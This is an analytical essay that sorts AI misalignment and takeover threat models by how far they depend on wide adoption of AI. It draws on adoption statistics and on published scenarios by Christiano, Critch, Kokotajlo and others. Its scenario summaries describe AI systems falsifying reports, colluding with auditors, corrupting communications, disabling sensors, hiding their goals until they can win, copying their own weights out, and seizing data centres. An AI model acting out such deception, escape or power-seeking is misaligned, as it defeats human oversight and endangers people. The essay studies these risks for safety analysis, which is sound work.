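# Which AI misalignment scenarios depend on widespread deployment

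## Deployment, adoption and proliferation: what the words mean

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals, or optimises for results, that its developers or users did not intend. Most misalignment is small, such as a chatbot flattering its users or a coding tool deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are concerned that a very capable system could do enormous harm in pursuit of the wrong goal. To argue about that possibility, they need a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a hazard could lead to serious harm. Many threat models end in takeover, where AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future.

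Threat models differ in how much of the world has to be using AI before the harm can happen. In some, AI already runs banks, ministries and supply chains before anything goes wrong. Others involve only one model and the company that built it. A scenario is adoption-dependent if it cannot happen unless people use AI widely, and capability-triggered if it depends on what one system can do, however few people use it. Adoption-assisted scenarios are in between. They can happen without wide use, but wider use lowers their capability threshold, which is the lowest level of AI capability at which a scenario could succeed.

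All of this leans on the words "use" and "deployment", and people use both words loosely.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, and they can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains its support chatbot to limit the number of complaints that reach a human employee, and the chatbot learns to make the employee hard to find. The training worked, but the company chose a bad objective. Researchers call this outer misalignment. The company used the complaint count as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

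Inner misalignment arises when the objective is sound but the system learns a different goal that also fits the training. For example, an owner who wants her dog to stay off the sofa scolds it whenever she finds it there and praises it for lying on the floor. After a month, she never sees it on the sofa again. But the dog has learned to stay off the sofa only while she is at home, and she can't tell the difference because its rule matches hers in every case she can check.

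The border between the two kinds is blurry, because one could call the dog owner's rewards incomplete, which would make this a case of a bad objective too. But the two still differ in practice. A better target would fix the chatbot, while the dog's owner already has the right target but can't tell from the dog's good behaviour in front of her which rule it learned.

### From the training run to the handing over of decisions

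A model can pass through six stages, and writers apply the word "deployment" to several of them.

1. Training. The developer adjusts the model on data and practice tasks. Nobody relies on the model yet, although it may already be running code on the company's machines.
2. Internal deployment. People inside the company that built the model use it, whether or not outsiders have access.
3. Partner access. The developer lets in a few chosen outsiders, such as safety testers or large customers.
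4. Public deployment. The developer releases the model to outside users at large, through a website or app, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
5. Adoption. People and organisations outside the developer actually use it. The spread of that use over time is diffusion.
6. Delegation. Users let the system make decisions, where before it drafted or advised.

The steps on this list need not happen in order. A model can stay in internal deployment for months or permanently, and the developer's staff then work with a better model than anyone outside can buy. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Delegation can also come early, since a laboratory could let a model approve changes to its own code before any outsider has heard of the model. Rogue deployment, in which AI agents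 run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, is not on the list because nobody decides on it.

OpenAI's "dots" show that the later stages need not happen together. Dots, introduced in September 2026, are personal agents that stay on and act without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), the company first offered them on its Pro plans and some business plans, then extended them in December to the $20-a-month Plus plan. This widened public deployment. In ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces, dots are on by default, so an employee may have one without having chosen it, which hardly counts as adoption. A dot can sign in to websites with the user's permission, and it decides for itself which missed emails to flag. It can also pay for things, but the user confirms every payment. Some small decisions have therefore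 passed to the agent, but the user still decides whether to spend money.

Scholars of how technologies spread divide the sequence differently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates invention (a language model), innovation (a product such as an AI code editor) and diffusion, which he splits into early adoption and society's later adaptation to the technology. Benchmarks measure invention, studies of whether a product makes people better at their work measure innovation, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation. Each step is also slowed by different things, including the time people need to learn a tool and the time firms and legislatures need to reorganise around it. Narayanan concludes that AI's transformative effects will take decades to unfold.

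This scheme is sensible for judging when AI will change the economy, but it has no separate category for a developer's use of its own model before release, and a fair number of misalignment scenarios take place at that stage.

### Proliferation is a different axis

Proliferation is growth in the number of organisations that can build or independently run a model of a given capability. These organisations could keep a model running even if everyone else switched theirs off. Proliferation is easy to confuse with adoption, which is measured by the number of users, because both involve AI "spreading".

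Adoption can be high while proliferation is low, and the reverse. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reports October 2026 payment data from Ramp, a finance platform that tracks more than 85,000 American companies. Of these, 56.8% paid for AI services, and among the paying firms 44.8% used models from Anthropic and 40.6% used models from OpenAI. Tens of thousands of companies had therefore adopted AI, but much of what they used came from two developers. Conversely, if anyone may download a model's weights but few customers want it, hundreds of organisations could run it independently even though it would barely show up in a survey of users.

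The distinction matters once something goes wrong. A company that serves a model from its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already copied.

### Counting people, counting firms

Measured by individual users, AI has spread very fast. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's disclosures of ChatGPT's weekly users: 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by September or October 2026, a twelvefold rise in under three years. At a briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI again reported more than 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million people paying. These are the company's statements about its own product, and a weekly user may have asked only one question.

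Surveys of individuals also show wide use, though it varies by age. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports OECD estimates that 37% of individuals used generative AI in 2025. The share was 68% among 16- to 24-year-olds and 14% among 55- to 74-year-olds.

Adoption looks different among firms. The most useful series for the United States comes from the Census Bureau, which asks employer businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share saying yes was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026, 24.6% in early October and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1.

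Only about 10% of the surveyed businesses responded during the months when the Bureau added detailed AI questions (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The question has also changed twice, and Willison (2026) sets out the wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes that September. Under the broader wording, about 30% of them said yes by February 2026. Much of the increase on a chart that spans this change is due to the new wording.

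In October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the Bureau began asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% when the wording changed, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Because the question changed, the early October figure is the last one strictly comparable with earlier ones.

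A count of firms also gives small firms the same weight as large ones. In the Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 32% when firms are weighted by employment. By early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine, according to Willison's averages of six successive surveys. Firms also don't always know about, or count, their workers' use of AI. Workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, in some cases without any formal adoption by the employer.

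Other surveys put the share far higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's programme for small businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 participants at all levels of their organisations.

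| Source | Who answered, or whose payments | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census series in Kent Applied | US employer businesses | AI in any business function in the last two weeks (to November 1, 2026) | 25.0% |
| Ramp data in Inc. Russia | Ramp's US customers | Payment for an AI service in October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use by the firm | 69% |
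| Goldman Sachs survey in The Tribune | Alumni of a US small-business programme | Use by the business (August 2026) | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey's survey participants | Regular use in at least one function (May–June 2026) | 89% |

These numbers could all be accurate for the groups sampled, but people who answer a consultancy's AI survey, graduates of a business course and customers of a digital finance platform are probably not typical. The figures become misleading when they are reported without the sample. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) draws on Ramp's data, yet its summary says that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. The Census figures don't support that. Nathan Goldschlag raises another problem in an article for the Economic Innovation Group, one that even a perfect sample wouldn't solve. A firm that needs AI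 to make what it sells and a firm that has only automated its customer service both "use" AI, but clearly in different ways.

AI use looks less extensive when measured by depth. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Ramp's median customer spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Narayanan makes the same point with an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

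The data are thinnest on delegation, the stage that matters most to several takeover scenarios. McKinsey's survey comes closest to measuring it. The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed flat at 22%. These figures don't show what the agents may decide or whether a person signs off. The Census supplement suggests that firms are quite cautious. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it solely to augment tasks, and production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions where AI was rarest.

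### What "slow diffusion" and "requires deployment" leave out

"AI is diffusing slowly" can be true of firms and false of chatbots at the same time. A person can start using ChatGPT for free without asking anyone, while a firm has to connect the tool to its existing systems, find people who know how to run it, and may be unsure how data-protection law applies. The OECD lists all three problems among the obstacles for smaller businesses. Whether adoption by firms counts as slow also depends on the comparison. The Census figure rose by about two-fifths in under eleven months, with the survey question unchanged. That is slow compared with ChatGPT, but fairly quick for a technology that most firms still do not report using.

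Which measure of deployment matters depends on the threat model. The number of weekly users is the relevant measure if AI causes harm by persuading very many individuals. If the harm comes from automated control of payments or power grids, the relevant measure is how much a small number of large organisations delegate to AI, and the share of all American firms that used AI in the last two weeks is almost irrelevant.

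The claim "this risk requires deployment" has the same problem. Suppose a model doing research for the company that built it copies its own weights to an outside computer. This scenario requires deployment if the word includes internal deployment, but not if it means release to the public, and it doesn't depend on adoption in either case. Someone who accepts the claim in the first sense and concludes that slow uptake by businesses gives us more time has moved from the second stage to the fifth without an argument. The inference is much stronger for a scenario in which companies and governments gradually let AI systems run their affairs, because that harm cannot begin until a great many outsiders have reached the sixth stage.

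## How to test whether a scenario needs adoption

People often describe misalignment scenarios without stating how much adoption they assume, so the reader has to work it out. A scenario can rely heavily on adoption at one step and not at all at the next, so it helps to write it out as five links and examine each one separately.

1. Goal: where does the misaligned goal come from?
2. Concealment: why does nobody notice it in time?
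3. Power: where does the system get the means to do great harm?
4. Resistance: why do the people who try to stop it fail?
5. Irreversibility: why can't people undo the result afterwards?

The test is whether each link in the scenario would still hold if almost nobody outside the developer used the system. The developer's own staff can still use it heavily, since that is internal deployment. If the scenario involves many systems from several companies, the test assumes that outsiders hardly use any of them.

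Suppose a developer trains AI agents to reduce reported shipping delays, and the agents learn to falsify the reports. Shipping companies buy the agents, see excellent reports and lay off their human schedulers. Some years later, food stops reaching several cities and nobody is left who can run the routes by hand. Without adoption, the goal link still holds, because the developer could train the same bad goal into a model it never sold. Concealment could hold too, since false reports might fool the developer's own testers. But the power link fails, because the agents control freight only if shipping companies give them that control. The scenario therefore needs adoption, but only by a modest number of large shipping companies.

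A scenario may not need adoption even if one of its links fails without it, because something else could replace that link. For example, a very capable AI might break into the shipping companies' scheduling software, and then nobody would need to have bought the AI. Whether this is still the same scenario depends on how broadly one describes it. "An AI disrupts food supplies" needs less adoption than "the shipping companies' own AI agents disrupt food supplies", because the broader description allows more routes to the harm. Two people can disagree about whether a scenario needs adoption only because one of them has the broader version in mind, so it helps to agree on the description before applying the test.

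Wide adoption can cause disruption without making it permanent. Even at full adoption in the freight story, the companies could presumably rehire schedulers within months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could spread, argues that essential institutions that depend on the same models may fail all at once, but that severe disruption is still far from a permanent catastrophe.

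Resistance also deserves more attention than it usually gets in slow scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two prominent gradual scenarios for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include the feedback that makes the danger worse but omit the feedback that would hold it back, such as organised political resistance. His historical examples give reason to expect opposition, but they don't show that it would succeed. Still, a scenario that needs years of visible adoption to give AI its power also gives opponents years to organise, so it should include an explanation of why they lose.

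### The threshold as a function of adoption

We can state the test more exactly. Let *A* be adoption, from 0 (no outside use) to 1 (use wherever possible), on whichever measure suits the scenario. For the freight story, that would be the share of cargo that AI schedules. Let *C* be the AI's capability on some scale, and let *C\*(A)* be the capability threshold when adoption is *A*. The scenario is possible only when *C* ≥ *C\*(A)*.

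Each link has a threshold of its own, *c₁(A)* to *c₅(A)*. Since all five links have to hold, the most demanding one sets the threshold for the whole scenario:

*C\*(A)* = max{*c₁(A)*, *c₂(A)*, *c₃(A)*, *c₄(A)*, *c₅(A)*}

Where a link could hold by several routes, its threshold is that of the easiest route. The three kinds of scenario then correspond to three shapes of *C\*(A)*:

- Adoption-dependent: below some minimum level of adoption, *C\*(A)* has no finite value. No amount of capability makes the scenario possible.
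- Adoption-assisted: *C\*(A)* is finite even at zero adoption and falls as adoption rises.
- Capability-triggered: *C\*(A)* is flat.

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the shapes. Capability runs on an arbitrary scale on which higher is more capable.

| Adoption *A* | Adoption-dependent | Adoption-assisted | Capability-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | impossible | 90 | 85 |
| 10% | impossible | 85 | 85 |
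| 30% | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 85 |

Suppose the best AI's capability is 80 and rises by 5 points a year. If adoption is 30%, the adoption-dependent and adoption-assisted scenarios are already possible. If adoption stays at 10%, the adoption-assisted scenario becomes possible in a year, when capability reaches 85, but the adoption-dependent one never does. The capability-triggered scenario becomes possible in a year in both cases. A scenario that meets its threshold is possible but may still be very unlikely.

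Under this formula, a scenario is adoption-assisted only if adoption makes its hardest link easier. Suppose wide use would make it easy for an AI to gain power, but hiding its goals from its developer requires a capability of 85 however many customers there are. *C\*(A)* is then at least 85 at every level of adoption, even where gaining power is easy.

A real system could be brilliant at hacking and poor at persuasion, so a single number can't describe its capability. The threshold could also rise with adoption over some range, for example if banks and power companies use AI to catch intruders.

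### Why speed is a poor substitute

The best-known comparison of takeover scenarios doesn't use adoption as one of its main categories. In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios by three variables: speed (whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest), whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. One of the seven scenarios comes from Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). This table adds the last column to their comparison.

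| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Wide use before takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box: one system rapidly outstrips humanity | Fast | One | Outer or inner | No |
| Flash economy: AI systems divide up industry within months | Fast | Many | Outer | Yes |
| What failure looks like, part 1: AI gradually optimises society for proxies | Slow | Many | Outer | Yes |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story: AI makes the world look good to its overseers | Slow | Many | Outer | Yes |
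| Production Web: automated companies maximise output | Slow | Many | Outer | Yes |
| What failure looks like, part 2: influence-seeking AI exploits a crisis | Slow | Many | Inner | Yes |
| Soft takeoff: one AI project pulls ahead of the rest | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Yes |

All five slow scenarios involve wide use, so speed might seem a reasonable proxy for adoption. Clarke and Martin link the two because nobody has time to react in a fast scenario, whereas in a slow one people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. The scenario's author then has to explain why they do, usually by citing strong competitive pressure.

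But the match isn't exact even among these seven. The flash economy is fast, yet by its second year people depend thoroughly on AI-run industry. The table also has no scenario in which capability grows slowly and outsiders hardly use the AI, though nothing rules one out. A company could improve a model over several years, use it only for its own research and lose control of it at the end. Sorting by speed would group this scenario with Production Web, even though slow adoption wouldn't prevent it.

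"Speed" also has several meanings, some much closer to adoption than others, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects a number of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time between roughly human-level AI and AI that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intelligence, so a takeoff could be slow or fast by his definition with no customers at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year, which is hard to imagine without wide use. Tobias Baumann looks at how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises, which is very nearly a measure of adoption. Tom Davidson measures capability, which may be far ahead of what employers let AI do. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human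 jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Clarke and Martin come closest to describing *C\*(A)* in a follow-up that compares how capable the AI has to be in each scenario. An AI that starts with nothing has to be extremely capable to take over, whereas one that already runs factories and infrastructure can be less capable. If people hand over enough decisions, the AI doesn't need to seize power. Clarke and Martin are much less sure how capable an AI would have to be if it started from nothing. Economic reasoning suggests that it would need a substantial fraction of the world's resources to prevail against everyone else. History suggests that it might need far less, since a few people with no great initial advantage have gained control of large parts of the world. This disagreement is about the height of *C\*(0)* and has no direct bearing on whether the curve falls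 as adoption rises, but people arguing about adoption often confuse the two questions.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Another distinction looks even more like the one between capability-triggered and adoption-dependent scenarios. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event whose effects spread everywhere at once, resulting in human extinction or permanent decline. In the accumulative case, many AI systems cause smaller, local disruptions that spread through particular parts of society and build up, weakening society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

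Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost every aspect of daily life. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has polluted public debate, and surveillance has eroded trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. As written, the scenario needs adoption, because the job losses and much of the fragility come from widespread use of AI.

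The distinction is about how the harm unfolds, though, and an abrupt catastrophe can also need adoption. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes cases in which many AI systems interact and suddenly destabilise financial markets or infrastructure, which can't happen until AI is operating in many places. It separates these cases from misalignment because no single system has to be pursuing a harmful goal. Harm can also accumulate without many users. Some of the damage in Kasirzadeh's example comes from cybercriminals and from small laboratories that use AI to design pathogens, and a few such groups could do a great deal of harm over the years even if most firms didn't use AI.

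*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" more narrowly than Kasirzadeh does. It describes accumulative risk as developing through repeated interactions between users and AI, and focuses on widespread daily use. Accumulative risk in this sense comes close to implying adoption, which it doesn't in Kasirzadeh's.

Her example is also hard to fit to the five-link test, because it has no single misaligned system to follow from goal to catastrophe. Several harms reinforce one another, and people deliberately cause some of them. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would have to become more complicated to cover a wider range of causal mechanisms. The same is true of the five-link test. For a scenario like this one,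 it is better to test each harm separately and then ask whether the collapse would still happen without the harms that need adoption.

### A mixed case: soft takeoff

Kokotajlo's scenario is a good test because it begins with AI throughout the economy and ends with one dominant project. Of the five views compared in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, his is the only one in which AI changes the world significantly before the critical capability threshold and a single project can still get massively ahead.

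Kokotajlo argued that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to take over the world, even if progress is gradual. He put the chance at 30% or more in a "soft takeoff", where AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so at that faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. The leading project could build this lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Spies and leaks would narrow the lead, but he didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research. Investors or a government could fund the project while it had little to sell.

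None of the five links in this scenario requires wide adoption. The misaligned goal arises in training, so it needs no customers. Concealment doesn't need them either, because the leading companies "go quiet" and hoard their results, and an AI that expects to win later has a reason to behave well for now. Power comes from hardware and a research lead, which sales would help pay for, but a patient investor could pay instead. Resistance fails because the leader has outstripped everyone, including rivals with their own AI, and those rivals would probably be weaker in a world that used less AI. The result is irreversible because nobody left is strong enough to reverse it. Adoption may lower the capability the scenario requires by bringing in money, so the scenario is adoption-assisted at most.

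Wide deployment at the beginning may even work against the leader. In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose research moves at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, rivals produce 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 secret ones. The leader is three years ahead but would need to be 30 years ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold while the leader's stock of secrets stays the same, a three-year lead would be enough. But the rivals can now produce 300 ideas in 0.3 years, so the leader is still short by a factor of ten.

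The leader's stock of secrets would probably grow too. But Kokotajlo concluded that its lead in time would shrink dramatically if 90% of its new ideas came from public research. He still thought a decisive advantage was plausible if about 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside one corporation. So the scenario depends heavily on how concentrated research is, and the leader would find it harder to dominate if AI sped up everybody's research.

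The takeover in this scenario doesn't depend on wide deployment, which is only part of the setting, even if a summary opens with "many AI systems get deployed across the economy". A quick check is to delete the sentence about adoption and see whether any later step needed it. Clarke and Martin seem to have recognised that this scenario doesn't depend on adoption. Their follow-up lists the human decisions that each scenario requires, and it includes "choose to automate systems on a large-scale" for the other four slow scenarios but not for this one.

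### Adoption that nobody mentions

The opposite mistake is to overlook adoption because the author never mentions it. Kasirzadeh's account of decisive risk uses the thought experiment of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In Kasirzadeh's version, the AI's influence spreads quickly because modern infrastructure is extensively connected to it, and it has access to everything from manufacturing to energy grids. The scenario therefore assumes adoption, though it sounds like it is only about one system's capabilities.

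How did the AI get that access? If the operators of factories and grids connected it to their controls, the power link depends on adoption, and on delegation in particular. If it broke in over the internet, the link depends on its hacking skill. The scenario is capability-triggered only in the second case, and even then it needs factories that a computer can run remotely. Remotely run machines needn't contain any AI, but their owners may well install more of them as AI spreads. The same question applies to any scenario that gives a lone system drones, bank accounts or laboratories.

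A scenario can also depend on adoption for funding, which is even easier to miss. Kokotajlo's leading project can go for years without selling much, but someone has to pay for its computers, and private investors usually pay because they expect customers later. If adoption disappoints them, they may stop. The AI would need to be just as capable as before to take over, so *C\*(A)* would stay the same. But slow adoption could delay even a capability-triggered scenario by slowing the growth of *C*, unless a government or a very rich company keeps paying.

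## Gradual loss of control through systems spread across the economy

In some scenarios, adoption itself causes the harm. People hand work and decisions to AI because it performs well, and they can't take the decisions back when they later want to. The AI doesn't have to escape containment or defeat anyone. These scenarios seem to depend most clearly on widespread adoption, although one of them depends on it less than it appears to.

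### Getting what you measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. (The second part concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake.) A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work. If she wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she has to understand the question instead of counting results. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that can be measured, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we pursue the two kinds of goal.

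Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first, actual crime falls too, because the easiest way to get fewer reports is to send patrols where the burglaries are. Other forces see the results and buy the system. As it improves, it finds ways to reduce reports without reducing crime. In Christiano's version, law enforcement ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into feeling safe. Similarly, companies that AI steers towards profit eventually deceive consumers and capture their regulators. Investors still own shares, but when they try to use their money to change something, their advisers mislead them into thinking they have succeeded.

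People notice some of this, and for a while they can choose better proxies and ban the worst tricks. But as society becomes more complex, the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate it too, and the systems that do it also need a measurable target. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

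He explicitly assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI", which he considers less likely the faster AI progresses. With very fast progress, he thinks essentially the same problems would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. He seems right about where the bad goal comes from, since a laboratory can train models on misleading proxies for its own research. But a laboratory's mistakes about its research don't make anyone lose control of the police or the legislature. The laboratory version needs its own explanation of how the AI gains power, so it is better tested as a separate scenario.

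### A world where nothing looks wrong

Two years later, Christiano wrote a more detailed narrative, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and designs the robots they use. People can no longer judge a factory design by looking at it, so they judge it by its results. Some of the early systems cheat. The narrator's factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, producing an excellent fourth-quarter report that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the communications to make it seem that all is well.

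When an audit proves wrong, developers train on the corrected figures and add a large penalty, so the factory's AI learns to avoid anything that an investigation might later expose. They also audit the auditors and install more cameras. Each fix works, which makes the story more troubling than one about careless engineers. After many rounds of this, AI systems throughout the economy have learned to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. That is a good target only while people have another way to learn about problems, and they gradually lose it. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and AI builds both the machines and the sensors that watch them. Investigators who take a factory apart can't tell what its components are for. Eventually, machines disable the sensors, seize data centres and stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and none of this is reported.

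By then, people have already lost most of their control. In the middle of the story, they still understand enough to shut everything down, but the United States believes that stopping unless China does too would make it militarily irrelevant. Later, they can no longer tell whether a shutdown is needed.

Christiano didn't offer this as his main forecast. He assumed that, compared with what he expects, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. In the story, the world takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to a technological singularity, while his own guess ranged from three to 30 years. He would find the scenario significantly less frightening if progress were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He also thought the pace would depend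 partly on regulation and on whether rivalry between the United States and China led to very fast adoption. Slower adoption could therefore help people prevent this scenario as well as delay it.

### The Production Web and the Flash Economy

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of one story to show that it ends the same way no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

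The Production Web begins with software that automates management. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another and eventually need nothing from outside the group. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages. Loosely speaking, the companies maximise production, but their actual objectives are opaque because they come from training that rewarded productive business practices early in the boom.

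Regulators struggle to respond because the companies have switched to digital currencies, which leave auditors no useful paper trail, and because goods are so cheap that harm is hard to prove under competition law based on consumer welfare. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

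In other versions, engineers are the first to automate their jobs, or banks automate themselves, whereas in the first version companies bypass them. Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome in each version. Closing one company or aligning its AI might therefore achieve little, because others would continue.

The scenario assumes competitive pressure strong enough to eliminate dividends, which goes beyond the familiar pressure on businesses to automate. A fully automated company could be as efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who would spend them on food and houses. For humans to lose out, companies that reinvest all their profits must outgrow those that pay dividends, and owners and governments must fail to stop them.

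The Flash Economy describes a faster version of the story, lasting little more than a year. A company releases open-source bargaining software. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by software and earn digital currency by making deals. There are five on day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150, they have business arrangements with almost every major company. They later build up to 100,000 free houses a day, which keeps the public grateful. In the second year, DAO-run factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth's surface.

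The Flash Economy requires companies to do business with DAOs, which approach them by email with attractive offers, but it doesn't require them to install any AI. By day 90, many DAOs can model and deal with human institutions extremely reliably, and they use this skill to create the dependence they need. The scenario would fail if every company refused to trade with them, so it does need a kind of adoption. But a survey showing that few existing firms used AI on the first day would be only weak evidence against a Flash Economy, even though slow uptake by those firms is strong evidence against an early Production Web.

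| Scenario | Training target | Competitive pressure needed | When people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Good scores on proxies such as profit or reported crime | Enough that a state that slows down falls behind | Gradually, with no agreed moment |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Results that still look good after an investigation | Strong, especially between the United States and China | Mostly when they can no longer check what AI tells them, before the final seizure |
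| Production Web | Productive business practices | Strong enough to defeat companies that keep humans in charge or put people first | When they can no longer do without the companies or close them by force |
| Flash Economy | Productive deals | Weak among human firms at the start, strong among DAOs | Around the start of the second year |

### Institutions that stop needing people

All four stories involve AI with the wrong objective. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its operator had asked. They make six claims:

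1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
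5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse, as when an industry uses its wealth to shape regulation.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

In these claims, "aligned" describes institutions as well as AI. The second claim matters most. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment doesn't require that intent. For example, a government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that depends on human soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend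 on them less.

The paper cites US consumer spending, which is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of US GDP, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The first figure measures how the country spends its output and the second measures who earns the income from it, so they can't be added together. But they show that people are most of the market as well as most of the workforce. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and households have less to spend without a great deal of redistribution.

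To explain why people might let themselves gradually lose control, Kulveit and colleagues give four incentives to adopt AI in the economy. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose to competitors that don't. A developer can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people but face few equivalent rules for AI. The fourth, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, starts earliest. If students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes it more likely that AI will take over the occupation. A profession could therefore begin to shrink while hardly anyone in it was using AI.

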